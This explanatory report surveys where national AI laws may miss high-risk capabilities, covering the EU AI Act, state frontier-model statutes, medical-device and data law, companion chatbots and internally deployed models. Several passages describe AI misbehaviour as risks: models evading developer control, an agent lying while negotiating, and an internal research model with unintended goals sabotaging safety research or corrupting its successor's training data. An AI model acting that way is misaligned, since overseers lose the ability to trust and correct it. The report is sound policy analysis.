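# Gaps in AI regulation: high-risk capabilities that national laws may not reach

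## How laws attach to AI and what counts as a gap

AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments impose on people and companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules attach to things that governments regulated long before AI, such as a product on sale, a licensed activity, personal data, or a company with an office in the country. A few newer statutes apply based on how much computation was used to train a model. A dangerous capability can exist when none of these conditions is met. The result is a regulatory gap, meaning a serious risk to which no binding duty applies or on which no authority has power to act.

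The European Union adopted the first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. California followed in 2025 with a narrower law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and New York and Illinois finished similar laws in 2026. The US federal government has gone less far. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

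### Models, systems, developers and deployers

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. A system is what people use, and it combines a model with an interface, instructions, data and tools. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a customer-service line may be three systems running on one model.

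The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses a system in their own work. The European Commission gives the example of a company that makes a CV-screening tool (in EU terms, the provider) and a bank that uses it (the deployer). In the California, New York and Illinois statutes, however, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the developer is normally the one deploying it.

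Many gaps in AI regulation stem from the difference between a model and the systems built on it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that training fixes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. Inspecting a single application may not reveal these capabilities, so a law that covers only applications can miss a capability they all share.

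### High-risk capabilities and high-risk systems

A high-risk capability is a model ability that could lead to large-scale harm. This report covers the ability to give real help with a biological or cyber attack, act autonomously beyond anyone's control, automate AI research, and manipulate large numbers of people.

Existing statutes cover parts of that list. The AI Act has a category of "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, escape from human control, and the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses a narrower category, "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths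 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. California's list doesn't include mass manipulation unless it amounts to something like extortion or theft by false pretence. Neither list names automated AI research, although it may well contribute to the other dangers.

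The AI Act also has a category called "high-risk AI system", and the similar name causes a good deal of confusion. This category depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use for which its maker offers it. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or is intended for one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing.

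So a fairly simple program that ranks job applicants can be a high-risk system, while a general-purpose assistant that could help someone build a weapon is not one for that reason alone. The Act covers such an assistant, if at all, through the separate duties for models with systemic risk.

### Four questions that decide whether a law applies

Whether a regulatory law applies depends on what it regulates, which event triggers the duty, who bears the duty, and where the law applies. The CV-screening tool meets all four conditions because it is an AI system for a listed use, its maker places it on the market (first makes it available in the course of business, paid or free), the maker is a provider, and the market is the EU's. The maker must therefore assess the tool against the Act's requirements before release, register it in a public database and report serious incidents. These duties would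 not arise if any of the four conditions were unmet.

The most obvious place for a gap is in a law's definition of what it regulates. SB 53 covers only "foundation models", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It also sets a compute threshold, so a model is covered only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A powerful but specialised model doesn't meet the definition, whatever its size.

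A gap can also arise when the event that triggers a law's duties has not yet happened. Under the AI Act, research, development and prototyping before release trigger no duties. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this design to product law, which is based on the assumptions that development ends before use begins, that the danger lies in outside use, and that duties should therefore start at market entry. Those assumptions fit household appliances better than a model that its developer uses in-house before any release. Lawmakers don't have to adopt them. Kwon and Casper note that US drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

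Who has duties under an AI law can depend on how the law defines "person". Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer must be a "person", defined by a list that runs from individuals and companies to "any other nongovernmental organization". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same list. On the natural reading, a government agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under either statute.

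The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The AI Act also covers providers outside the EU who place a system or model on the EU market.

### The main laws in December 2026

The table shows what triggers the EU Act and each of the three American state laws on frontier models, who has duties under them, and which authority is responsible. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

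| Law | Trigger | Who bears the duties | Authority | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (amended July 2026) | Placing a system or model on the EU market, or putting a system into service or using it in the EU; further duties for models with systemic risk, with a presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Providers and deployers of systems; providers of general-purpose models | European Commission for general-purpose models; market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
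| California SB 53 | Training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers; heavier duties for large ones | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same threshold, plus a link to New York | Same division | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | January 2027 |
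| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same threshold; large developers active in Illinois must also register | Same division | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |

The state laws are similar. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The main addition in Illinois is that a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

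A single statute can contain several triggers, as SB 53 does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Releasing a new frontier model triggers a public transparency report. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, triggers a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days.

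These are mostly duties to document and disclose information. None of the three statutes requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model, though a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty.

There is less binding law elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues mapped the law as it stood at the end of July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions they found concern what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one enforceable duty may matter more than a dozen strategy documents. The lack of an evaluation duty outside the EU does not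 depend on the counting and is the more informative result.

### Two meanings of "outside jurisdiction"

People who call an AI risk "outside jurisdiction" may mean that no law covers the subject or that no authority has a mandate over it. A specialised model that a company trains in San Francisco is within California's territory, but SB 53 imposes no duty on the company.

A gap can also mean that a law covers the subject but the person or conduct is beyond the state's territory. In such cases, the law may apply on paper but be hard to enforce. EU law binds a foreign provider that places a model on the EU market, but if the provider has no staff, property or bank account in Europe, the authorities may have little to seize and nobody to summon. Schwab and colleagues describe all the states in their sample as being in this position, having to govern models from companies they can neither license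 nor tax.

A legislature can fix missing coverage on its own by amending a definition or giving an agency a mandate. But to reach a foreign company's assets, it needs help from another government or control over something the company wants, such as access to the country's market.

### True gaps, exemptions, unclear law and unenforced law

Commentators tend to call any failure to regulate a dangerous capability a gap, but these failures have different causes and need different remedies. A true gap, where no law covers the capability, needs new law. If lawmakers deliberately exempted the capability, someone has to persuade them to reverse that decision. If the law is unclear, a court or regulator can settle what it means. If the law is not enforced, the remedy is mostly staff, money and the will to use them.

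If a model trained only on biological data could help design a dangerous virus, it would fall into a true gap in these laws. All three state laws cover only models trained on broad data sets, and the EU's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. Nothing in SB 53's findings suggests that legislators considered such a model and decided to leave it out.

A true gap can also exist where a law imposes a duty that no one has the power to enforce. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The RAISE Act's penalty clause for failing to report has the same limit. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report an incident, and face no penalty under either clause. Other state laws might still provide a remedy, since both statutes leave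 existing remedies in place.

The RAISE Act deliberately exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Its omission of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, is harder to classify. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how New York adopted California's definition of a covered model and dropped distilled models in the process. Legislators may have intended this, or it may have been a side effect of copying California.

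Some exemptions rest on factual assumptions that can go out of date. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also found that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If a small developer's model acquires one of the listed capabilities, the reason for the exemption no longer holds and the exemption becomes a gap. The statute provides for some review by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

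A law can also be unclear about what it covers. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company reviews its safety measures before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the statute doesn't define "extensively", so it is unclear whether a hundred engineers using a model every day would qualify. Until a court or an official decides, each company follows its own interpretation, and the cautious ones bear compliance costs that their rivals avoid.

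A law can also be clear and in force but have no effect because nobody enforces it. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, so a large developer that misses the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident faces no civil penalty if the Attorney General does nothing. Outsiders would struggle to detect the violation, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and a lack of lawsuits could also mean that every developer complied. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement of the EU Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. If he is right, Europe's main problem is a lack of political will to enforce existing duties, and adding more duties would not help much.

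In December 2026 the New York and Illinois laws have been enacted but are not yet in force, so a risk that only they cover is a true gap until they take effect. Delays have also affected the EU's high-risk rules. Before the July 2026 amendment, the European Commission argued for more time to apply them because the European standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. An order to write rules binds the agencies that must write them but puts no duty on developers until the rules exist. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom gave California agencies such an order, telling them to develop AI safety regulations two years after he vetoed a tougher bill, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November his office published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*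 (2026), which announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

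## General-purpose models under product, sector and data laws

Three older kinds of law could in principle apply to a harmful AI model. Product law covers things that companies sell for a stated use, sector law covers activities that need a licence, such as medicine or banking, and data law covers the handling of information about identifiable people. A general-purpose model can cause serious harm without meeting any of these conditions. Medicine is a useful example because medical products have some of the strictest rules.

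Suppose two products run on the same model. One is a certified medical device sold for diagnosing blood disorders. The other is a general chatbot whose maker states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Given the same symptoms and blood results, both answer that the patient has iron-deficiency anaemia, and both miss the bowel tumour causing it. The harm to the patient is the same, but the device maker had to produce clinical evidence before selling the product and must monitor it for problems afterwards, while the chatbot maker may have neither duty.

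The legal difference is the intended purpose. Under the UK definition, given in the guidance document *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, this is the use the manufacturer describes in its labelling, instructions and promotional materials. The manufacturer writes all three, so it has considerable control over whether device law applies.

Relying on the maker's stated purpose works tolerably well for older products. A company that denies its blood analyser has any medical use won't sell many to hospitals. Customers buy a general chatbot for other reasons, so its maker loses little by disclaiming medical use, and people can still ask it for a diagnosis.

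### The American test for medical software

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded some software for health professionals from this definition in 2016. The current guidance on that exclusion is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

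- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or body sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result in a patient's record or a published guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

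If the company sold its anaemia software only to doctors, it might escape device rules. The FDA does not intend to enforce them against software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a diagnosis for a clinician to review. But if the same software analysed a scan, it would be a device. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because the doctor has no time to check its reasoning. A large language model could still have trouble meeting the last criterion, because the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data and validation studies behind the software's advice.

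Software that advises patients or their carers gets no such exclusion, and the FDA treats it as meeting the definition of a device. A chatbot whose maker intends it to give patients medical advice is therefore more likely to be regulated than a tool for doctors.

In practice the FDA leaves general chatbots alone. In January 2026 its then commissioner, Marty Makary, said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. The certified product in the example is still hypothetical in the United States. The FDA told MedTech Dive that it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. Companies have mostly kept to products that don't trigger device rules.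 In 2024, for instance, Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative feature that makes "wellness" recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature for review.

Some lawyers think the FDA could act now. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue this in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, which concerns ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026, and it uses health records that users upload. OpenAI states that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile reply that the FDA may infer a product's intended use from any relevant source, including its design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. They argue that if OpenAI knows people ask for diagnoses and doesn't build the product to refuse, diagnosis is one of its intended uses.

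The argument is plausible but broad. Almost any general chatbot will discuss symptoms, so if a lack of safeguards shows intent, nearly all of them are medical devices. Martin and Peile also give a narrower reason, that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a user's own records, unlike an older health website. Until the FDA or a court accepts some version of this reasoning, the chatbot falls under law that is unclear and unenforced. That is different from a gap in the law, because the FDA may already have the power to regulate it.

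### The European and British tests

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of member-state representatives, published the EU's main guidance, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The guidance is not legally binding. To meet its test, software must do more than store, transmit or search data, must do so for the benefit of individual patients, and must have a medical intended purpose. The chatbot in the example meets the first two conditions, and its maker's disclaimer is meant to keep it from meeting the third.

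According to *Software*, a guidance page from the Finnish medicines regulator Fimea, manufacturers assess for themselves whether their software has a medical purpose, almost always case by case. A manufacturer that claims a specific medical purpose must have clinical evidence for it, under European Commission guidance. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions also falls into a risk class that an outside body must check before sale. A company that decides its product has no medical purpose avoids these requirements unless an authority disagrees.

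The Austrian law firm DORDA doubts that a disclaimer is enough to exempt a chatbot from medical device rules. DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* argues that a chatbot that acts even partly as a medical device should be regulated as one. The firm would consider how specific and personal the advice is, how likely people are to follow it, and whether a mistake could hurt them.

Britain's regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on the problem in February 2026 with people from industry, the health service and universities. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy. One case was an AI health coach made by the company Numan, which is currently a wellness product. Numan wanted the coach to explain customers' blood results, and delegates thought that interpreting a person's medical data could bring it close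 to the boundary of device law. They also found the rules on "direct diagnosis" unclear. For example, they were unsure whether telling a user that they are anaemic counts as a diagnosis when telling them that they have low iron does not.

The delegates thought that "You have this disease" suggested a medical device and "You may have this disease" did not. This distinction is weak because a developer could train a model to add "may" to every diagnosis without making patients any less likely to act on it. The delegates also concluded, more soundly, that simple disclaimers are insufficient and that a product's actual functions and risks should decide its status.

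The delegates also noticed that strict rules for certified devices could push people towards products that nobody has tested for medical use. A regulated product needs safeguards that stop it from answering questions outside its validated purpose, which makes it less attractive. When it refuses to answer, patients can turn to a general chatbot that answers everything. The delegates recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether.

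### Licensed activities

Sector law usually applies to people or companies that carry out a licensed activity. A doctor who uses the anaemia device still answers to a licensing authority for the diagnosis, and a bank still answers to its supervisor for a credit decision it made with AI. But when a patient consults a chatbot at home, no licensed professional is involved. Legislatures wrote licensing rules for human beings, with examinations and disciplinary hearings in mind, which makes it harder to argue that the chatbot is practising medicine without a licence.

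In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices. A model that does a doctor's job does not fit neatly into either system. As the FDA considers rules for generative AI devices, some legal experts have questioned its authority over products that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

Legislatures can extend a licensing rule to software. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The rule clearly covers an app that calls itself a therapist, but less clearly covers a general chatbot that consoles a depressed user. For biological and cyber attacks, legislatures have much less licensing law to extend, since nobody needs a professional licence to explain virology or look for flaws in software.

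### How the AI Act gained a chapter on general-purpose models

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act also depended on intended purpose. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes how the drafters built the proposal around AI systems and assumed that each system would have a particular use. The proposal had four tiers. It banned some practices, put heavy duties on high-risk uses, and required transparency from systems that talk to people or generate content. Everything else had no extra duties before release.

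OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. The proposal assumed that a system's purpose could determine its risk tier, but ChatGPT had no particular purpose. It also assumed that a company would develop and sell a whole system, whereas OpenAI's model could run inside other companies' products, as it does in Microsoft's Copilot.

Meyers and colleagues think that lawmakers could have kept the original structure. The seller of a system would have remained responsible for it, whichever model it used, and the system's risk tier would have depended on its use. But companies that built systems objected that they could not answer for risks inside a model they had bought, while model developers argued that the risks became real only once someone had built a system. Lawmakers wanted to stop the two sides from blaming each other, and had also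 come to believe that some risks come from the model itself, however it is used.

EU lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. The Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the addition as a shift from earlier drafts that dealt only with end uses. Developers must document how they built and tested a model and give information to companies that build on it. They have further duties if the model poses systemic risk.

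A disclaimer about intended purpose no longer exempts general-purpose models from the law, but the new duties are quite different from a device maker's. The developer of the model behind the anaemia chatbot must write technical documentation, though the chapter does not require a clinical study of its diagnoses.

The Act also requires little follow-up after release. Meyers and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them on the market or report serious incidents. The Act also doesn't require these developers and the companies that build on their models to share information about such incidents. If a company learned that its chatbot, built on one of these models, kept missing tumours, the Act would not require it to tell the model's developer. Lawmakers may have left out these duties on purpose, to keep burdens down. If so,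 the omission is an exemption, and a risky one where the same model runs in hundreds of products.

### Autonomous agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, email or other software. Agents raise the ChatGPT problem in a new form. The general-purpose chapter covers models, not systems such as agents, and the high-risk rules cover systems with a particular use, which an agent may not have.

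Meyers and colleagues argue that an agent's legal status could therefore change from task to task. An office agent might write advertising copy, which triggers few duties, and then rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The provider could make the agent follow the high-risk rules all the time, but they would then apply to many harmless tasks.

The high-risk rules are also written as if a task has right answers. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which for the anaemia device can be measured by how often it makes the correct diagnosis. Accuracy is much harder to define for an agent that negotiates for its user and could get a better deal by lying. Another difficulty is that the Act puts most duties on the provider, although much of the danger comes from the deployer's choice of the agent's goals, its permissions and the environment in which it works.

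Moving agents into the general-purpose chapter would not solve the problem. Training compute is a poor measure of an agent's risk, which depends heavily on what the agent can access. The Act's category of "general-purpose AI system" might fit agents, but few of its provisions use the term.

Meyers and colleagues would rely more on supervised trials, monitoring after release and incident reports. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the paper support or input, and both would probably welcome lighter duties before release. The paper's analysis of the categories still holds up. Its remedy is better suited to harms that happen often and do limited damage, because companies can learn from the early cases. They would have little opportunity to learn this way if an agent helped with one successful attack on a power grid.

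### Companion chatbots

Some gaps became visible only after people were hurt. Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character over weeks or months of conversation. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the best-known companion service, after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, died by suicide.

The older laws offered little protection before the harm occurred. The company sold entertainment, so its product had no medical purpose, and it employed no therapist whom a licensing board could discipline. Yet in one study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to the same article.

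New York and California have since passed laws for these products. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, adds protections for children and lets injured users sue. The California law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for customer-service bots and some others. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a company can't avoid the law merely by calling its product an assistant.

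General-purpose chatbots have led to similar complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. If the states win, their cases will show that officials can use existing law against a general-purpose product, though only after harm has occurred.

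### Sexualised images

In early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed. Grok is a general-purpose tool, and photo editing is an ordinary function of such tools.

British law already covered much of this. Making sexual images of children was a crime, and so was sharing intimate images of an adult, real or fake, without consent. In 2025 Parliament had also made it a crime to create such images of adults, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal.

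The company's duties were less complete. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which applies to services where users share content with one another. Ofcom found that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. It therefore had power over the company's conduct when someone made an image with Grok on X, but not when someone made the same image with the same model in the Grok app. The government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

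The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The AI Act's list of banned practices did not include tools that make sexual images of people without their consent until the July 2026 amendment added them.

Both governments acted within months, which is fast for legislation. Their case was unusually easy because the victims were identifiable, the evidence was public and almost nobody was willing to defend the practice. If a model could help with a biological weapon, there would be no such evidence until someone used that ability.

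### Data protection

Data law has had more immediate effects on chatbot makers than product or sector law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and no way to check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI challenged. The authority had also acted against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, and it fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025.

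A national regulator used a law from 2016 to take a leading chatbot offline within months of its launch, and obtained changes to the product. Those changes affected what OpenAI told people, how it used their data and who could open an account, but they did not alter the model's abilities.

Data law applies to the conversation with the anaemia chatbot. Blood results are health data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to have a legal basis for processing them and to keep them secure. Someone could even argue that a wrong diagnosis breaches the duty to keep personal data accurate. But none of these duties amounts to testing the model's medical judgement before release.

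Now suppose the user asks how to make a virus spread more easily, or how to break into the control system of a waterworks. The GDPR governs how the company stores the user's account and messages, but it doesn't require the company to withhold the answer, which contains no information about an identifiable person. A data protection authority might order the model offline because the developer had trained it on personal data unlawfully. That ground would apply whether or not the model was dangerous, so it wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained only on scientific papers and computer code.

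### Where existing rules cluster

One researcher tried to measure how well current rules cover different AI risks by scoring 21 prominent governance instruments against 29 types of risk. The instruments included the EU AI Act, international declarations and AI companies' own safety policies. For each risk, an instrument scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention only, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

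The researcher also sorted the risks into eight groups and scored each instrument on each group. In 58 percent of these combinations, the instrument did not address the risks, and in another 30 percent it only mentioned them. Only 2 percent involved provisions with enforcement, nearly all of them in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. AI alignment and control risks had the highest average score, 1.04, while human and societal risks averaged 0.35 and economic risks 0.30.

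The researcher argues that rules cluster where institutions already have suitable tools. AI companies already run safety tests and publish documentation, so rules about these are easy to write. Responding to mass unemployment would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. The difference was larger on security risks, where the policy scored 2.3 and the Act 0.5.

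The low overall average is less informative than it seems, because a declaration of principles would not be expected to contain penalties and a law on one subject scores zero on all the others. The differences between groups of risks are more informative, but they could also result from how the instruments were selected. The researcher chose them partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and documents about frontier AI naturally discuss control more than unemployment. The scores are also one person's judgement. They are consistent with the explanation about institutions but do little to confirm it.

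### Whether existing regulators can adapt

Many lawyers and officials think that sector regulators can deal with general-purpose models by adapting their existing powers. These agencies know their fields. A hospital regulator, for example, understands misdiagnosis better than a new AI office would. Adapting existing powers can also be faster than passing new laws, as the Italian actions showed.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The range of possible questions and answers may be too large to test in full, so the agency is considering a competence assessment modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. It might also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring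 afterwards. It has also proposed confidential files in which the developer of an underlying model could describe it to the FDA without revealing trade secrets to the device maker, according to MedTech Dive.

These ideas would improve the regulation of the certified device but do much less about the chatbot. The FDA would evaluate the final product people use, not the underlying model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Submitting a file on the model would be voluntary. A company that disclaims medical use would still have no product to submit, unless the agency adopted the broader view of intended use that Martin and Peile defend. The FDA also left open whether its existing legal authority is enough for the approaches in the paper.

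Whether existing rules are adapted to cover the chatbot depends mainly on the FDA's willingness to act. The agency has a mandate over diagnosis, a definition that arguably covers the product, and staff who can judge medical evidence. It is much harder to name an agency with a comparable mandate and expertise for a model that can plan a cyberattack or help design a pathogen. Regulators can extend their powers within subjects they already oversee, but few oversee general scientific and technical advice.

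## Models used only inside the company that built them

Internal deployment means using an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it, for real work such as writing code or running experiments. If a law's duties begin when a company sells or releases a model, they do not apply while the model is used only internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023 (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2026), and a company may never release a model. According to Andrš, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

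### Why internal models can be riskier than public ones

Outsiders often can't yet use a developer's most capable model. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions. Companies usually add filters and train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Their own researchers often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, according to Kwon and Casper. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a public chatbot can't do. An employee with the right permissions could maliciously or mistakenly change the system's instructions so that it uses this access to cause harm.

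Researchers worry most about companies using their models for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI's researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its own development, and it made them four times as productive on average. Pistillo notes that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini models, has made training those models more efficient. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

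Automated research is a problem for laws that apply only when a model is released, because one model's faults can pass to the next. Charnock and colleagues warn that a research model with unintended goals, or one that an intruder has tampered with, could distort safety research, leave weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. A regulator that examines only the successor would not see the research model that helped produce it.

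Kwon and Casper compared how four regimes dealt with internal models in January 2026. These were the EU AI Act with its code of practice (a voluntary document developers can follow to show they comply with the chapter on general-purpose models), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps. It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. Compliance checks happen at set points, while the systems change continually. Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

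### Market placement and own use under the EU Act

Scope is hardest to determine in the EU, because the AI Act does not say whether it covers internal deployment. Suppose a Californian company builds a research agent on a new general-purpose model, gives it to engineers in San Francisco and Dublin, and has no plan to release it.

The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". The agent is a system and the Dublin engineers use it in the EU, so Pistillo argues that the Act can reasonably cover it. Coverage alone would achieve little, because the Act puts its heaviest duties for systems on listed high-risk uses, which do not include AI research.

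The duties that matter for the agent, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, are in the chapter on general-purpose models. For these models, the Act's scope clause mentions placing on the market but not putting into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from these definitions that the Act has a structural loophole for unreleased models, though it accepts that the text is open to interpretation.

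Pistillo offers two replies. The first is that "placing on the market" is broader than it seems, because it includes supplying a model for use in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation extends a similar phrase to use in a trader's own business. On this reading, the company places the model on the market when it gives it to its Dublin staff. Pistillo concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words. It also leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

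Pistillo finds the other reply more persuasive. Recital 97 of the Act says that once a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model can do little research without an interface, tools and access to the company's computers, and adding these turns it into a system. So nearly every internal model that does serious work would come under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

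The Commission's guidelines on the chapter also list a model that a company uses for "internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market. But Recital 97 exempts a company from the duties if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights.

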